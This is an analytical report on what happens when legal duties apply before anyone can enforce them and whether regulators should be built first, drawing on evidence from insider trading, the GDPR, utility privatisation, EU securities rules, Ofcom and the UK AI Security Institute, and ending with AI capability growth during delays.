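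The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned 64 examinations for 2026, down from the 200 it completed in 2024. It opened two investigations between February 2025 and January 2026 and dropped 18 lawsuits. Consumers sent it about 897,000 complaints in June 2026, up from 535,000 in January 2025. The GAO, Congress's audit office, also describes closed examinations and abandoned cases in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Most of the law that the bureau enforces had not changed, so banks and lenders kept their duties but were less likely to be examined.

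The CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, defended the cuts in Congress in July 2026 and described the agency he had taken over as "weaponized", according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026). The bureau has called most of the lawsuits it had under way "agency overreach". The watchdog did not judge how large the bureau should be, and noted that the Dodd-Frank Act sets no minimum number of examinations. Legislators who want a regulator to maintain a certain level of activity would have to write that level into law, and a later legislature could still remove it.

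In March 2026 the bureau proposed a smaller staff cut that would keep 556 people, about a third of its April 2025 workforce. An appeals court blocked it from carrying out the plan immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its staff union to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

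President Trump's nominee for director is Brian Johnson, an executive at Capital One, the bank in the bureau's first enforcement case. A Senate committee backed Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had not voted by early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged senators to approve the nomination (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026). If senators have not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the court case over the layoffs resumes the next day.

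## What happens when duties apply before anyone can enforce them?

A duty that nobody can enforce still affects behaviour. Companies that obey it may lose business to those that do not, a new regulator may receive more work than it can handle, and companies may learn that breaches go unpunished. But some people follow a rule because it exists, and companies may prepare because they expect penalties later. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, and the harm is clearest where enforcement had no start date or never began.

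### How can an unenforced law leave honest companies worse off?

In *When No Law is Better than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) argue that an unenforced law can be worse than no law. Their argument applies to prisoner's dilemmas, where everyone would gain if everyone obeyed, but each person gains even more by breaking the rule while others obey. It also assumes that some people obey without the threat of a penalty, perhaps out of conscience or because friends and colleagues would disapprove if they didn't.

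Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell software that ranks job applicants. If both test it for bias, employers trust the products and buy more of them. If neither does, scandals put employers off. If only one tests, the other undercuts its price and takes most of the market. The table gives each company's yearly profit in millions of euros.

| | Birch tests | Birch does not test |
| --- | --- | --- |
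| **Alder tests** | Alder 6, Birch 6 | Alder 1, Birch 9 |
| **Alder does not test** | Alder 9, Birch 1 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

Without a law, neither company tests. If Alder tests, Birch earns €9 million by skipping the tests and €6 million by doing them. If Alder does not test, Birch earns €4 million by skipping them and €1 million by doing them. Either way, Birch earns €3 million more by skipping the tests. The same is true for Alder, so both skip them and earn €4 million each.

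Now suppose the Hiring Software Act requires testing but nobody enforces it. Alder obeys the law on principle, while Birch obeys only if it would otherwise pay a penalty. Alder's profit falls from €4 million to €1 million, leaving it worse off than with no law, while Birch's rises from €4 million to €9 million.

Enforcement changes the result if the expected penalty exceeds the €3 million that Birch gains by breaking the law while Alder obeys it. If the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed €12 million. Both companies then test and earn €6 million each.

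In the example, the honest company loses, but the two companies together earn more under the unenforced law (10) than under no law (8). They would earn less than with no law if, for example, Birch made only 7 by cheating and Alder made nothing. Bhattacharya and Daouk acknowledge that their argument covers only the people who obey, and that judging the effect on society as a whole would require weighing those people's losses against everyone else's gains. Job applicants, whom the table leaves out, gain a little because Alder's software is now tested, but Birch's untested software ranks most of them.

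### What happened with insider-trading laws?

Bhattacharya and Daouk tested the argument on insider trading, in which company insiders buy or sell its shares using information the public lacks. Outside investors lose money to these insiders, so they demand a higher return for holding shares. That return is the cost of equity, and when it rises, raising money becomes more expensive for companies.

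In their model, the harm to outsiders is the insiders' share of all traders multiplied by the quality of their information, where 0 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. Suppose a market has 100 ordinary traders and 50 insiders who predict correctly 60% of the time (a quality of 0.2). With no law, all 50 insiders trade and make up a third of the market, so the harm is about 0.07. If an unenforced law stops 25 of them, the other 25 face less competition and can earn enough to pay for perfect information. They make up only a fifth of the market, but the harm triples to 0.2. Outsiders would be worse off than with no law even if only eight insiders kept trading. This holds only if perfect information is cheap enough for the remaining insiders to buy but too expensive when all 50 are trading.

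Mexico seems to fit this description. It passed an insider-trading law in 1975 but had not enforced it by 1998. In the conference talk *When No Law Is Better Than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya reported that Mexican share prices did not react when companies announced news between 1994 and 1997. The researchers considered five explanations and ruled out all but widespread insider trading, which would have moved the prices before the announcements.

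*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider-trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. The cost of equity did not change when a country introduced a law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

Their 2009 study used monthly share returns from 22 developed and 33 emerging markets between 1969 and 1998, and estimated the effect of an unenforced law separately. They treated a law as enforced from its first prosecution. They assumed that, until then, investors' expectation of enforcement faded to 37% of its full strength in the first year after enactment, 14% in the second and 5% in the third. The table gives their main estimates of the change in the cost of equity, in percentage points a month.

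| | Emerging markets | Developed markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law that investors no longer expect anyone to enforce | Up 2.7 | No significant change |
| Law after the first prosecution | Down 1.6 | Down 0.8 |

A rise of 2.7 points a month is more than 30 points a year, which is too large to take literally. Almost none of the 55 markets returned that much in an average month. Two simpler methods gave increases of 1.0 and 2.1 points. All three estimates are increases, so the direction is more credible than the size.

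The study has other limitations. Counting prosecutions misses out-of-court settlements and supervision so strict that nobody dares to break the law. The researchers also used the returns that shareholders actually received, which can rise on good news as well as when investors demand more. They allowed for the possibility that a high cost of equity leads countries to pass laws, but no statistical method fully replaces an experiment. When they replaced the "emerging market" label with five other signs that many people ignore the law, only corruption and controls on foreign investment gave the same result, and the other three gave no significant result.

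Even prosecution may not make a law fully effective. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, a study of 48 countries, found that enforcing insider trading laws for the first time made share prices reflect more information about individual companies, but mostly in developed markets.

### How far does this apply to AI laws?

Bhattacharya and Daouk limit their conclusion to countries with low respect for the rule of law. In less corrupt countries, the cost of equity fell after an insider-trading law even when nobody enforced it. Most EU states are closer to that second group, so the AI Act's unenforced duties should do less damage than the Mexican law did. They may still do some, because shares became harder to trade after an unenforced law in developed markets too. The proportion of days on which prices did not move rose there by about two percentage points.

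The argument also depends on the forbidden conduct protecting the person who engages in it, as a gun may protect its owner from other armed people. Bhattacharya and Daouk exclude pollution laws for this reason, because a factory does not protect itself from its neighbours' smoke by producing more of its own. Many AI duties, like pollution laws, are meant to prevent harm to others. Biased hiring software harms applicants, and each company that fixes its product helps some of them whatever its competitors do. Safety testing of advanced models is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that delays a release for testing can lose customers to one that does not.

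The insider-trading laws also went unenforced for much longer than most grace periods last. In Bhattacharya and Daouk's sample, 53 of the 55 countries had a law by 1998, but 18 of those had never prosecuted anyone. In the other 35, the median wait between enactment and the first prosecution was five years, and the United States took 27. Providers of general-purpose AI models had a one-year grace period with a published end date, so they had good reason to expect enforcement. An honest company can bear a disadvantage for one year more easily than for five, especially if it knows when its competitors will face enforcement.

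Companies that cooperated with the AI Office during that year carried an extra burden, because the office could not penalise those that held back. Nobody appears to have measured whether the cooperative companies lost business, and documenting a model probably costs little compared with training it.

### Giving a young regulator too much too soon

An early application date can also harm the regulator. In *Capability Traps?* (2010), Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews use the term "premature load bearing" for giving an institution tasks that are still too complex and too heavy for it. They argue that the institution fails at the tasks and that the failure makes it less able to improve later.

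For example, the Software Authority might have ten employees when the duty to test hiring software begins. Applicants send it 500 complaints in the first month, and sellers ask hundreds of questions about what counts as a proper test. The staff are so busy answering them that they never write investigation procedures. When the Authority finally brings a case, a court dismisses it because the company did not get a proper hearing. Good investigators leave, applicants stop complaining, and the government sees little reason to increase the budget. A regulator with no power to penalise can still get stuck this way, because complaints and questions start when the duty does.

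Pritchett and colleagues connect this problem to a habit of copying the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their ability to do the job. A country can have a modern statute, an agency and an organisation chart, and still be unable to carry out inspections. Donors and governments reward the appearance of reform, then give the new agency the same tasks as the one it was copied from. A government that names an AI authority to meet a deadline but gives it no technical staff would be doing something similar.

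Pritchett and colleagues also estimate how fast governments can improve. Using two international ratings of government quality, they took the 20 countries that had improved fastest and calculated how long other countries would need at the same pace. Moving up by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a country and the average, would take about 12 years on one rating and 14 on the other. Going from Somalia's level to Singapore's would take 67 or 87 years, depending on the rating. They present these figures as illustrations, since the ratings are rough and cover short periods.

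Their evidence comes from whole governments in poor and fragile states, so it is of little use for predicting how fast a single agency in a rich country can grow. Europe's data protection authorities are a closer comparison with AI regulators. They became slow under the GDPR's workload but did not collapse. Brazil's authority started late but still went on to issue fines.

The theory therefore identifies a real risk, but experience in richer countries suggests that an overloaded regulator there is more likely to build up a backlog than to fail completely. The risk is greater for a new authority than for an existing one that takes on a new law, because the new one has no established procedures or reputation.

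### Can a rule change behaviour without penalties?

Some people change their behavior as soon as a law sets out what they should do. Depoorter and Tontrup, in *Aspirational Laws in Action* (2023), tested this in a German bistro soon after the country banned smoking in public places. The bistro had a main room, where staff enforced the ban, and a second room, where they never did. State law let the owner exempt the second room by putting up a sign. The researchers randomly chose which days the sign was up, so smoking in that room was legal on some days and illegal on others, with no penalty on either.

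A hidden device measured smoke in the air. Non-smokers in the second room breathed air with 25% more particles on days when smoking was legal than on days when it was banned. The unenforced ban had therefore led some smokers to smoke less or not at all, though the air was still far from clean.

Non-smokers in the second room also left earlier and spent less under the ban, even though the air was cleaner. They stayed for 54 minutes on average and spent about €6.80 each, compared with 66 minutes and €10.15 when smoking was legal. On days with the ban, those who shared the room with a smoker left about seven minutes earlier than those who did not. In interviews at the door, non-smokers gave much the same views on smoking under both rules, so the ban had not changed their opinions. Depoorter and Tontrup conclude that people resent having a right ignored even when they do not mind the conduct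 itself.

The researchers observed 244 individuals or groups over only nine days, with three days for each rule and three for the main room. Each rule applied for a whole day, so an unusual crowd on one day could have affected the results, but the researchers found no differences between the three weekends, which makes this less likely.

Depoorter and Tontrup conclude that the people a law is meant to protect can feel worse off when others openly break it, but that their annoyance can also create pressure for enforcement or shame people into obeying.

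This pressure depends on people being able to see the breach. People bothered by smoke can see who is smoking, but a job applicant cannot see whether a company tested its software. Stating a norm should therefore work better for visible AI duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, than for record-keeping or internal safety tests. Companies are also less likely to feel embarrassed than a smoker in a small room, though their employees and customers may care.

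### Websites and the GDPR deadline

Companies may also prepare for a law because they expect penalties. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines how websites reacted when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, two years after its enactment. Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data. The GDPR made sharing this data riskier, so websites could reduce their risk by using fewer vendors.

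The researchers built a list from the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned 27,303 sites up to 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018. They connected through France so the sites would treat them as visitors protected by the GDPR, and recorded every vendor each homepage contacted.

| | Just before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
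| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All vendors per site | 14.5 | Down about 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | Down 24% | Still down 6% |

About three-quarters of the fall in vendors came within two days of the deadline, when penalties became possible. Johnson and colleagues found little sign that websites had cut vendors during the two years they were given to adjust after the law passed. Some may have spent that time on work that outsiders couldn't see, such as auditing their data.

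Fear of fines probably explains part of this. Websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than those with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because a fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company that earns little in the EU could therefore be fined far more than it earns there. A desire to follow the rule would not obviously explain why sites with few EU visitors reacted more strongly.

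The researchers place more weight on the sudden fall than on the later recovery, which is harder to interpret. Websites had already increased their number of vendors by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so the number might have risen again under any level of enforcement. The researchers also had no clean comparison group, because websites outside the EU changed how they treated European visitors too.

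The evidence is better on how websites handled the consent rules. When a site relies on consent to process visitors' data, the GDPR requires that they opt in first. Most sites that asked for consent in 2018 instead made visitors opt out, and sites often contacted vendors before the visitor had answered. Regulators criticised these practices in reports, but the industry had settled on its own idea of compliance before anyone was fined for them. Johnson and colleagues date the first fines to December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

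An unenforced duty can weaken a law when companies that made cautious changes at the deadline see that nobody punishes their less cautious competitors, and copy them. The regulator then has to break established habits, which is harder than guiding companies while they are still deciding what to do. Depoorter and Tontrup mention a broader worry among legal scholars that people who see widespread lawbreaking lose respect for laws in general, but call the evidence on unenforced laws scant. The GDPR study supports the narrower claim about habits within one industry.

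The GDPR was legally enforceable throughout this time, so websites had no formal grace period. They could have been fined, but no fine came for two and a half years. A regulator that cannot yet penalise anyone may lose less credibility than one that can but doesn't, because companies can see that the law does not yet allow it to act. It loses that advantage if it still does nothing once its powers begin.

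The initial caution hurt small vendors because websites that cut back on vendors tended to keep the largest ones. A standard measure of market concentration rose by 17% within a week. Of the websites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one, 99% kept Google's. Website owners may have thought large vendors offered better products or lower legal risk. By the end of the year, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but concentration among advertising vendors was still 6% higher. AI laws could have a similar effect if companies that are unsure of their duties choose the best-known model provider as the safe option.

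### Enforcement through private lawsuits

Private lawsuits can enforce a duty without a regulator. If a law lets people sue from the application date, a rejected applicant can claim compensation from a company that did not test its software, even while the Software Authority is still hiring. Companies then have a reason to comply from the start, and those that do are at less of a disadvantage. The EU's legislators had a similar aim when they started the AI Act's bans before its penalties.

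Bhattacharya and Daouk summarise earlier research on securities laws, which found that private lawsuits and disclosure rules strengthened stock markets while public enforcement had little effect. They also cite a theory that public enforcement works best when victims do not know who harmed them. Victims of insider trading are in that position because trades are anonymous, whereas investors who buy shares because of a false prospectus know whom to sue.

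Many people harmed by AI, like victims of insider trading, have trouble finding out that they were harmed or by whom. Rejected job applicants may not know that software ranked them, which company made it, or whether a human reading the same application would have decided differently. A right to sue helps them only if employers must already disclose that they use such software and courts can order companies to hand over their test records. Without technical standards, judges also have to decide what counts as an adequate test, and different courts may disagree. Careful companies could then face lawsuits over tests they had good reason to think were sufficient.

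## Does building the regulator first improve later enforcement?

Building the regulator first probably improves enforcement, but most of the evidence is indirect. The closest statistical tests come from phone and electricity companies, and they measure investment and output after privatisation rather than enforcement. A study of EU securities law, which comes closer to enforcement, found that tighter rules helped markets mainly in countries that already regulated well, and that countries with weaker regulation did not catch up. In Britain, Ofcom and the AI Security Institute hired staff before they had a law to enforce, and their experience suggests which parts of preparation an early start can speed up.

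### Does it help to have a regulator before selling a phone company?

A government that sells its state phone company often sells a monopoly. Without a regulator, the new owner can raise prices or neglect customers who are expensive to reach. Buyers also want a regulator in place, because otherwise they cannot tell what prices a later one will allow. In the early 1990s many Western advisers still urged countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to sell first, expecting market institutions to follow.

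Wallsten (2002), in *Does sequencing matter?*, compared countries that set up a separate telecoms regulator before privatising with countries that did not. The first group had more telecoms investment and more fixed and mobile phone connections, and investors paid more for its phone companies. The journal version, *Of Carts and Horses* (2003), reports the same pattern. The data covered 197 countries from 1985 to 1999, according to Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*.

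Wallsten attributes the higher sale prices to clearer rules, since investors want extra compensation when the rules are unclear. Suppose a phone company would earn €100 million a year at today's prices but €40 million if a future regulator cut them. Investors who think both outcomes equally likely expect €70 million on average, but they will pay less for the company than if the €70 million were certain. If a regulator has already set prices that yield €70 million, most of that discount disappears.

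Wallsten's earlier study of 30 African and Latin American countries, *An Empirical Analysis*, found a similar result. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, privatisation alone did not make phone companies more efficient and had to come with regulatory capacity.

### The same question in electricity

Zhang and colleagues studied 25 developing countries with privatised electricity generation, using data from 1985 to 2001. They compared each country with itself over time and allowed for income, urbanisation, industry and economic freedom. They estimated whether privatisation went better where a regulator, or competition between generators, was already in place.

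| Already in place before privatisation | Electricity generated per person | Generating capacity per person | Output per unit of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A regulator | Up 6% | Up 4% | No significant change at first |
| Competition | Up 6% | Up 5% | Up 5% |

The estimates for competition are less certain than the first two estimates for a regulator. With a regulator in place first, output per unit of capacity rose significantly after a one-year lag. Neither privatisation nor a regulator had a significant effect on its own. The results for output per worker were inconclusive, partly because some employment figures combined electricity and water workers.

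These gains are modest and rest on few countries. In Zhang and colleagues' list of dates, only eight countries clearly created a regulator first, one to six years before they privatised. Seven are in Latin America and the eighth is South Africa. Two of them, Nicaragua and South Africa, privatised in 2001, the last year of the data, so they provide almost no evidence of what happened afterwards.

Privatising first and creating a regulator later was even rarer. India, Kazakhstan and Pakistan did so, while Georgia, Panama and Senegal did both in the same year. The list shows no regulator for ten countries. The study is therefore stronger evidence that countries should have a regulator in place at privatisation than that creating one late does lasting harm.

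A regulator's effect is also hard to separate from that of competition. Countries that introduced either a regulator or competition before privatising had usually introduced both, and Zhang and colleagues never included the two sequences in the same estimate. Some of the 6% they attribute to a regulator may come from competition.

Their measure was also crude, because it counted a country as having a regulator if the country claimed to have an electricity agency outside a ministry's direct control. India's Data Protection Board would have passed a similar test on the day the government created it, before it had any members.

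### More phone access, but higher prices

Ezzat, Cambini and Staropoli studied telecoms in 17 Middle Eastern and North African countries from 1995 to 2010. In *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, they found that more people had access to phone services where an independent regulator was set up before privatisation, but that fixed-line prices rose.

The researchers' summary, *Do reform sequences affect the telecommunications sector?*, gives two reasons for the higher prices. Governments stopped subsidising the phone company, and private operators captured some regulators, which came to serve the companies they oversaw. Weak institutions and corruption made this easier. The researchers still expect consumers to benefit in the long run, because high prices attract new competitors.

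Capture also complicates Wallsten's finding about sale prices. Investors might pay more for a company with a regulator because the regulator's rules are predictable or because they expect it to be lenient, and only the first reason would be good for consumers.

These three studies measure investment, output, access and prices after a sale, not enforcement, and a regulator can improve all four without penalising anyone. The mechanism also may not carry over to AI. A phone company's buyer commits money for decades and needs to know what it can charge, whereas AI companies have invested heavily without waiting for a regulator. Even so, AI companies, like others, spend more readily on long-lived systems when they know how the regulator will apply the rules. Those systems could include the ones they need to comply with the law.

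### Did well-run countries simply choose the better order?

A country that creates a regulator first may differ from others in ways that affect the results more than the order does. Suppose one country has capable officials and healthy public finances. It takes two years to set up a regulator, then sells its phone company. Another country is nearly bankrupt and sells at once to raise cash. The first country will probably have better phone service ten years later, even if setting up the regulator before the sale made no difference.

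Comparing each country with itself, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes the effect of differences between countries that stay the same over time, such as geography or a long tradition of competent administration, but not of those that change along with the reform. For example, a new government might create a regulator in 1994 and start collecting unpaid electricity bills in the same year. The bill collection would raise output, but the comparison would attribute the increase to the regulator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest, for example, that governments may sell failing generators quickly and keep better ones for longer, which leaves time to create a regulator first.

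Ezzat and colleagues went further by assuming that a country's institutions, politics and economy influence the order it chooses, and they used a two-stage method to allow for this. The first stage predicts each country's order from outside factors, and the second compares performance using the predicted order instead of the actual one. This isolates the effect of order only if those factors affect phone services solely through the order. That is hard to defend for a factor like institutional quality, which probably affects how well a country runs almost everything.

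The agreement between the studies is some evidence for their conclusion, since they cover different industries, regions and periods. But they could all share the same bias, so more studies of this kind would not settle the question.

### The same securities rules with different regulators

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016), in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, studied a case in which the EU wrote the rules and each country enforced them. A directive adopted in 2003 tightened the rules on insider trading and market manipulation, and another adopted in 2004 covered what listed companies must disclose. Both required every state to have an authority with proper powers, but each state decided how to staff it and how severely to punish breaches.

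The researchers measured liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade shares. Investors offer worse prices when they fear that the other party to a trade knows more than they do. If a regulator deters insider trading and makes companies publish honest accounts, that fear should fade and trading should get cheaper. Liquidity is therefore closer to a measure of enforcement than the number of phone lines is.

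According to the working paper (2011, revised 2015), states turned the directives into national law at different times. The disclosure directive, for instance, took effect in Germany and the UK in January 2007 but in the Czech Republic only in August 2009. The researchers could therefore compare, in the same quarter, countries where a directive had started with countries where it had not. They used more than 112,000 quarterly observations of companies in 26 European countries from 2001 to 2011.

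This only works if states did not time the laws to suit their markets. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that they did. Countries that were late with one directive tended to be late with the other. States also tended to be later if they had two chambers of parliament or had received more warning letters from the Commission about breaches of EU law. The slow pace of national lawmaking seems to have set the dates, which makes the average effect credible. Liquidity improved by about 11% after the insider-trading directive and 9% after the disclosure directive.

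Those averages combine countries with very different results. In countries whose governments already regulated well in 2003, liquidity improved by about 16% after the first directive and 14% after the second. In the other countries, neither directive had a significant effect. The next table also divides countries by how much their securities regulator grew between 2004 and 2009, relative to the number of listed companies.

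| Regulation in 2003 | Growth in regulator's staff | After the insider-trading directive | After the disclosure directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | Higher | Liquidity up 21% | Liquidity up 19% |
| Stronger | Lower | Up 8%, with weak significance | No significant change |
| Weaker | Higher | No significant change | Liquidity down about 13% |
| Weaker | Lower | No significant change | No significant change |

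Hiring was associated with large gains where regulation was already strong. Where regulation was weak, hiring was associated with no gain after one directive and an apparent loss after the other. When the researchers measured effort by maximum fines, supervisory powers and signs of tougher enforcement instead of staff growth, they again found the largest gains where both the earlier regulation and the new effort were strong. The gap between countries with stronger and weaker regulation widened.

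The loss is less alarming than it looks. Italy and Poland supply about nine-tenths of the observations from the six countries with weaker regulation and higher staff growth, and both adopted the disclosure directive in spring 2009, during a financial crisis. "Weaker" is also relative, because the researchers split countries at the middle of a general index of government regulation, which put France in the weaker half. But they got similar results with several other measures, including ones specific to securities law.

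A bigger limitation is that the differences between groups are less protected against bias than the average effect. Christensen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether money, bureaucracy, political pressure or something else explains why some countries gained more. In a post about the research, Leuz adds that the gains came largely from countries whose securities regulators were already relatively well staffed, and that the study did not measure the rules' costs.

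Two other results are more relevant to whether the regulator should be built first. The insider-trading directive mostly strengthened work that authorities were already doing, and its effect appeared almost at once. The disclosure directive required several countries to set up a new system for checking company accounts. In Sweden, for example, stock exchanges checked the accounts until a national authority took over in July 2007. The disclosure directive's effect grew over more than a year, as authorities hired and trained people. A country whose AI duties and regulator start on the same day should expect a similar delay.

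Markets also improved before regulators first enforced the new rules. Investors and insiders seem to have reacted to a regulator that looked able to act. This fits the case for building a regulator early better than Bhattacharya and Daouk's insider-trading research does, since they found no benefit until the first prosecution. The two findings are compatible because most EU countries already had credible authorities, while many countries in the older study did not.

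### What does this mean for 27 national AI authorities?

Like the securities directives, the AI Act creates one set of duties for the whole EU but leaves each state to choose, fund and staff the authorities that enforce them. If the pattern holds, the high-risk duties will protect people well in states with capable regulators and much less elsewhere. A rejected job applicant's chance of getting a proper investigation could differ more between countries after December 2027 than it does now.

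When a state names its authorities is a poor guide to which group it will join. Nine states had named both of their required AI authorities by June 2026. Six of them (Cyprus, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia) were in the weaker half of the 2003 index that Christensen and colleagues used. Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had named neither authority, were in the stronger half. Some of these countries have changed a great deal since 2003, but Christensen and colleagues likewise found no significant link between how early a country adopted the securities directives and how well it regulated.

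Past lateness predicts future lateness only loosely. Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland were among the last five countries in the study to adopt the disclosure directive, and all three were late with their AI authorities. Italy was second to last to adopt the directive, in 2009, but was among the first nine with its AI authorities.

The 16-month postponement will help some states more than others. A state with an experienced product safety or data protection authority can use the time to train its existing staff. A state without one may hire inspectors but still lack the managers, procedures and political support they need. Help aimed at weaker authorities, such as joint inspections with stronger ones, is more likely to narrow the gap than extra time for everyone.

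There are two reasons to expect smaller differences than in securities. The AI Act applies directly, so states have no opportunity to weaken its duties by rewriting them as national law. Many AI products are also sold across the EU, and a company that changes its software after an investigation in one country will often change it everywhere. A strong authority could therefore protect people in other states, but only from products also sold in its own state.

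### What did Ofcom gain by hiring early?

The British regulator Ofcom had already hired hundreds of people to work on online safety when the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and the National Audit Office had found its hiring roughly on schedule.

Giving the job to an existing regulator helped almost immediately. Ofcom published its first draft codes under the Online Safety Act, on illegal content, for consultation in November 2023, two weeks after the Act became law. A new authority would still have been hiring a chief executive at that point.

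Ofcom hired early and had hundreds of people in place at enactment, but the duties on illegal content became enforceable only in March 2025, almost 17 months later. Ofcom first had to consult on the codes, revise them and have them laid before Parliament. Most of that time was spent on steps that could not begin, or at least could not finish, until legislators had settled the text of the law, so more staff would have shortened the wait only a little.

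Ofcom then began enforcing fairly quickly. It issued its first fine under the Act in October 2025, about seven months after the illegal-content duties became enforceable. The data protection authorities in Brazil and South Africa took about two years to issue their first fines. Ofcom's first fine was £20,000, against the message board 4chan for not answering requests for information. In December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million over inadequate age checks.

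A fast first fine is limited evidence of success. Fining a website that ignores the regulator's letters is much easier than proving that a large platform's safety systems are inadequate, and 4chan's lawyers said the site would not pay its fine. Ofcom took on a harder case in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images users had made with its chatbot, Grok.

Ofcom's record cannot isolate the effect of building the regulator first either. Ofcom was an established regulator with money, lawyers and two decades of experience, in a country that scores well for regulation. Christensen and colleagues' results suggest that such a regulator would have done fairly well even if it had started hiring later. Starting early probably saved it a year or more, because hiring would otherwise have overlapped with the work on the codes or delayed it.

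### Can expertise become a substitute for law?

The UK government went further in preparing early by creating the AI Security Institute with no regulatory law for it to enforce. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce inside a government department, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. It tests advanced models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

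This arrangement let it build technical capacity quickly, because it did not have to wait for Parliament to define a high-risk system or for a standards body to agree on a metric. In 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. That year it and its American counterpart also published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute had no legal power to demand access. If a company refuses, a body without such powers can complain publicly or ask ministers to apply pressure, but it cannot fine the company or stop it from releasing the model. The EU's AI Office can now demand access, but it pays its staff less than the institute does and has no clear source of computing power.

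A government with a respected institute may feel less need to legislate, since it can cite the institute's testing as proof of oversight and companies can argue that their cooperation makes compulsion unnecessary. Britain's record gives this worry some support. In July 2024 the new government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute may also be reluctant to criticise a company in public if that could cost it access to the next model.

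That delay may have had other causes. Ministers also wanted investment from AI companies, and the United States turned against AI regulation in 2025. A government with no institute might have legislated just as slowly and would have known less about the models. The institute's work could also improve a future law, because a government that already employs people who test models is less likely to write a duty that nobody can test.

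If Parliament gives such a body enforcement powers, its staff will still have to learn to run cases that stand up in court, a skill they do not gain from testing. Some companies may also share less once their answers can lead to a fine.

### How much can a regulator learn without cases?

A regulator that spends years preparing may still be unready for its first difficult case. It can write procedures without discovering where they fail. It can also recruit investigators before there are cases for them to work on, and good staff may leave for jobs where they can use their training.

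*The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) covers 28 developing economies from 1980 to 2001. Countries with a regulatory law and a better-designed regulator had more generating capacity per person. The benefit kept growing for more than ten years, which Cubbin and Stern attribute to the regulators' growing experience and reputation. The result held when they tried to correct for the possibility that better-performing countries choose better regulators.

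Like the other utility studies, this one measures the industry's performance and does not measure enforcement directly. Its findings can also be read in two ways. If regulators take a decade to reach their full effect, governments should create them early. But if regulators improve by regulating, they will learn less in years spent waiting for duties to start than in years spent overseeing real companies.

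A regulator can get some of that experience before its main duties begin, as the European Central Bank did by reviewing banks' loans. Ofcom got it by regulating UK-based video-sharing platforms from November 2020, under a smaller law that came before the Online Safety Act. In July 2024, before the new duties became enforceable, it fined TikTok £1.875 million under that law for giving inaccurate answers to its questions about parental controls.

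National AI authorities have a similar opportunity. The AI Act's bans have carried penalties since August 2025, and its transparency duties have applied since August 2026. An authority that exists today can investigate a chatbot that does not tell people they are talking to a machine. It can use such cases to learn how to request documents, test a product and defend a decision before the Annex III duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. An authority named in autumn 2027 will have to learn all of this on high-risk systems.

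## How does fast AI progress change the cost of waiting?

Fast progress usually makes a delay more harmful, because AI products and regulators' knowledge of them both change before a law takes effect. Companies can also use the time to release products that will stay exempt after the law starts. But legislators who wait may learn enough to write a rule that works better for years. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on whether people can undo the harm done in the meantime and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

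### How much can AI change during a delay?

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same ones. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months.

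If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/3.6) over a delay of g months. Over a 16-month delay, it doubles about 4.4 times, which makes it roughly 22 times as long.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | A real delay of that length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold | The AI Office's year without enforcement powers |
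| 16 months | 22-fold | 5-fold | The postponement of the Annex III duties |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold | The preparation period for the GDPR |

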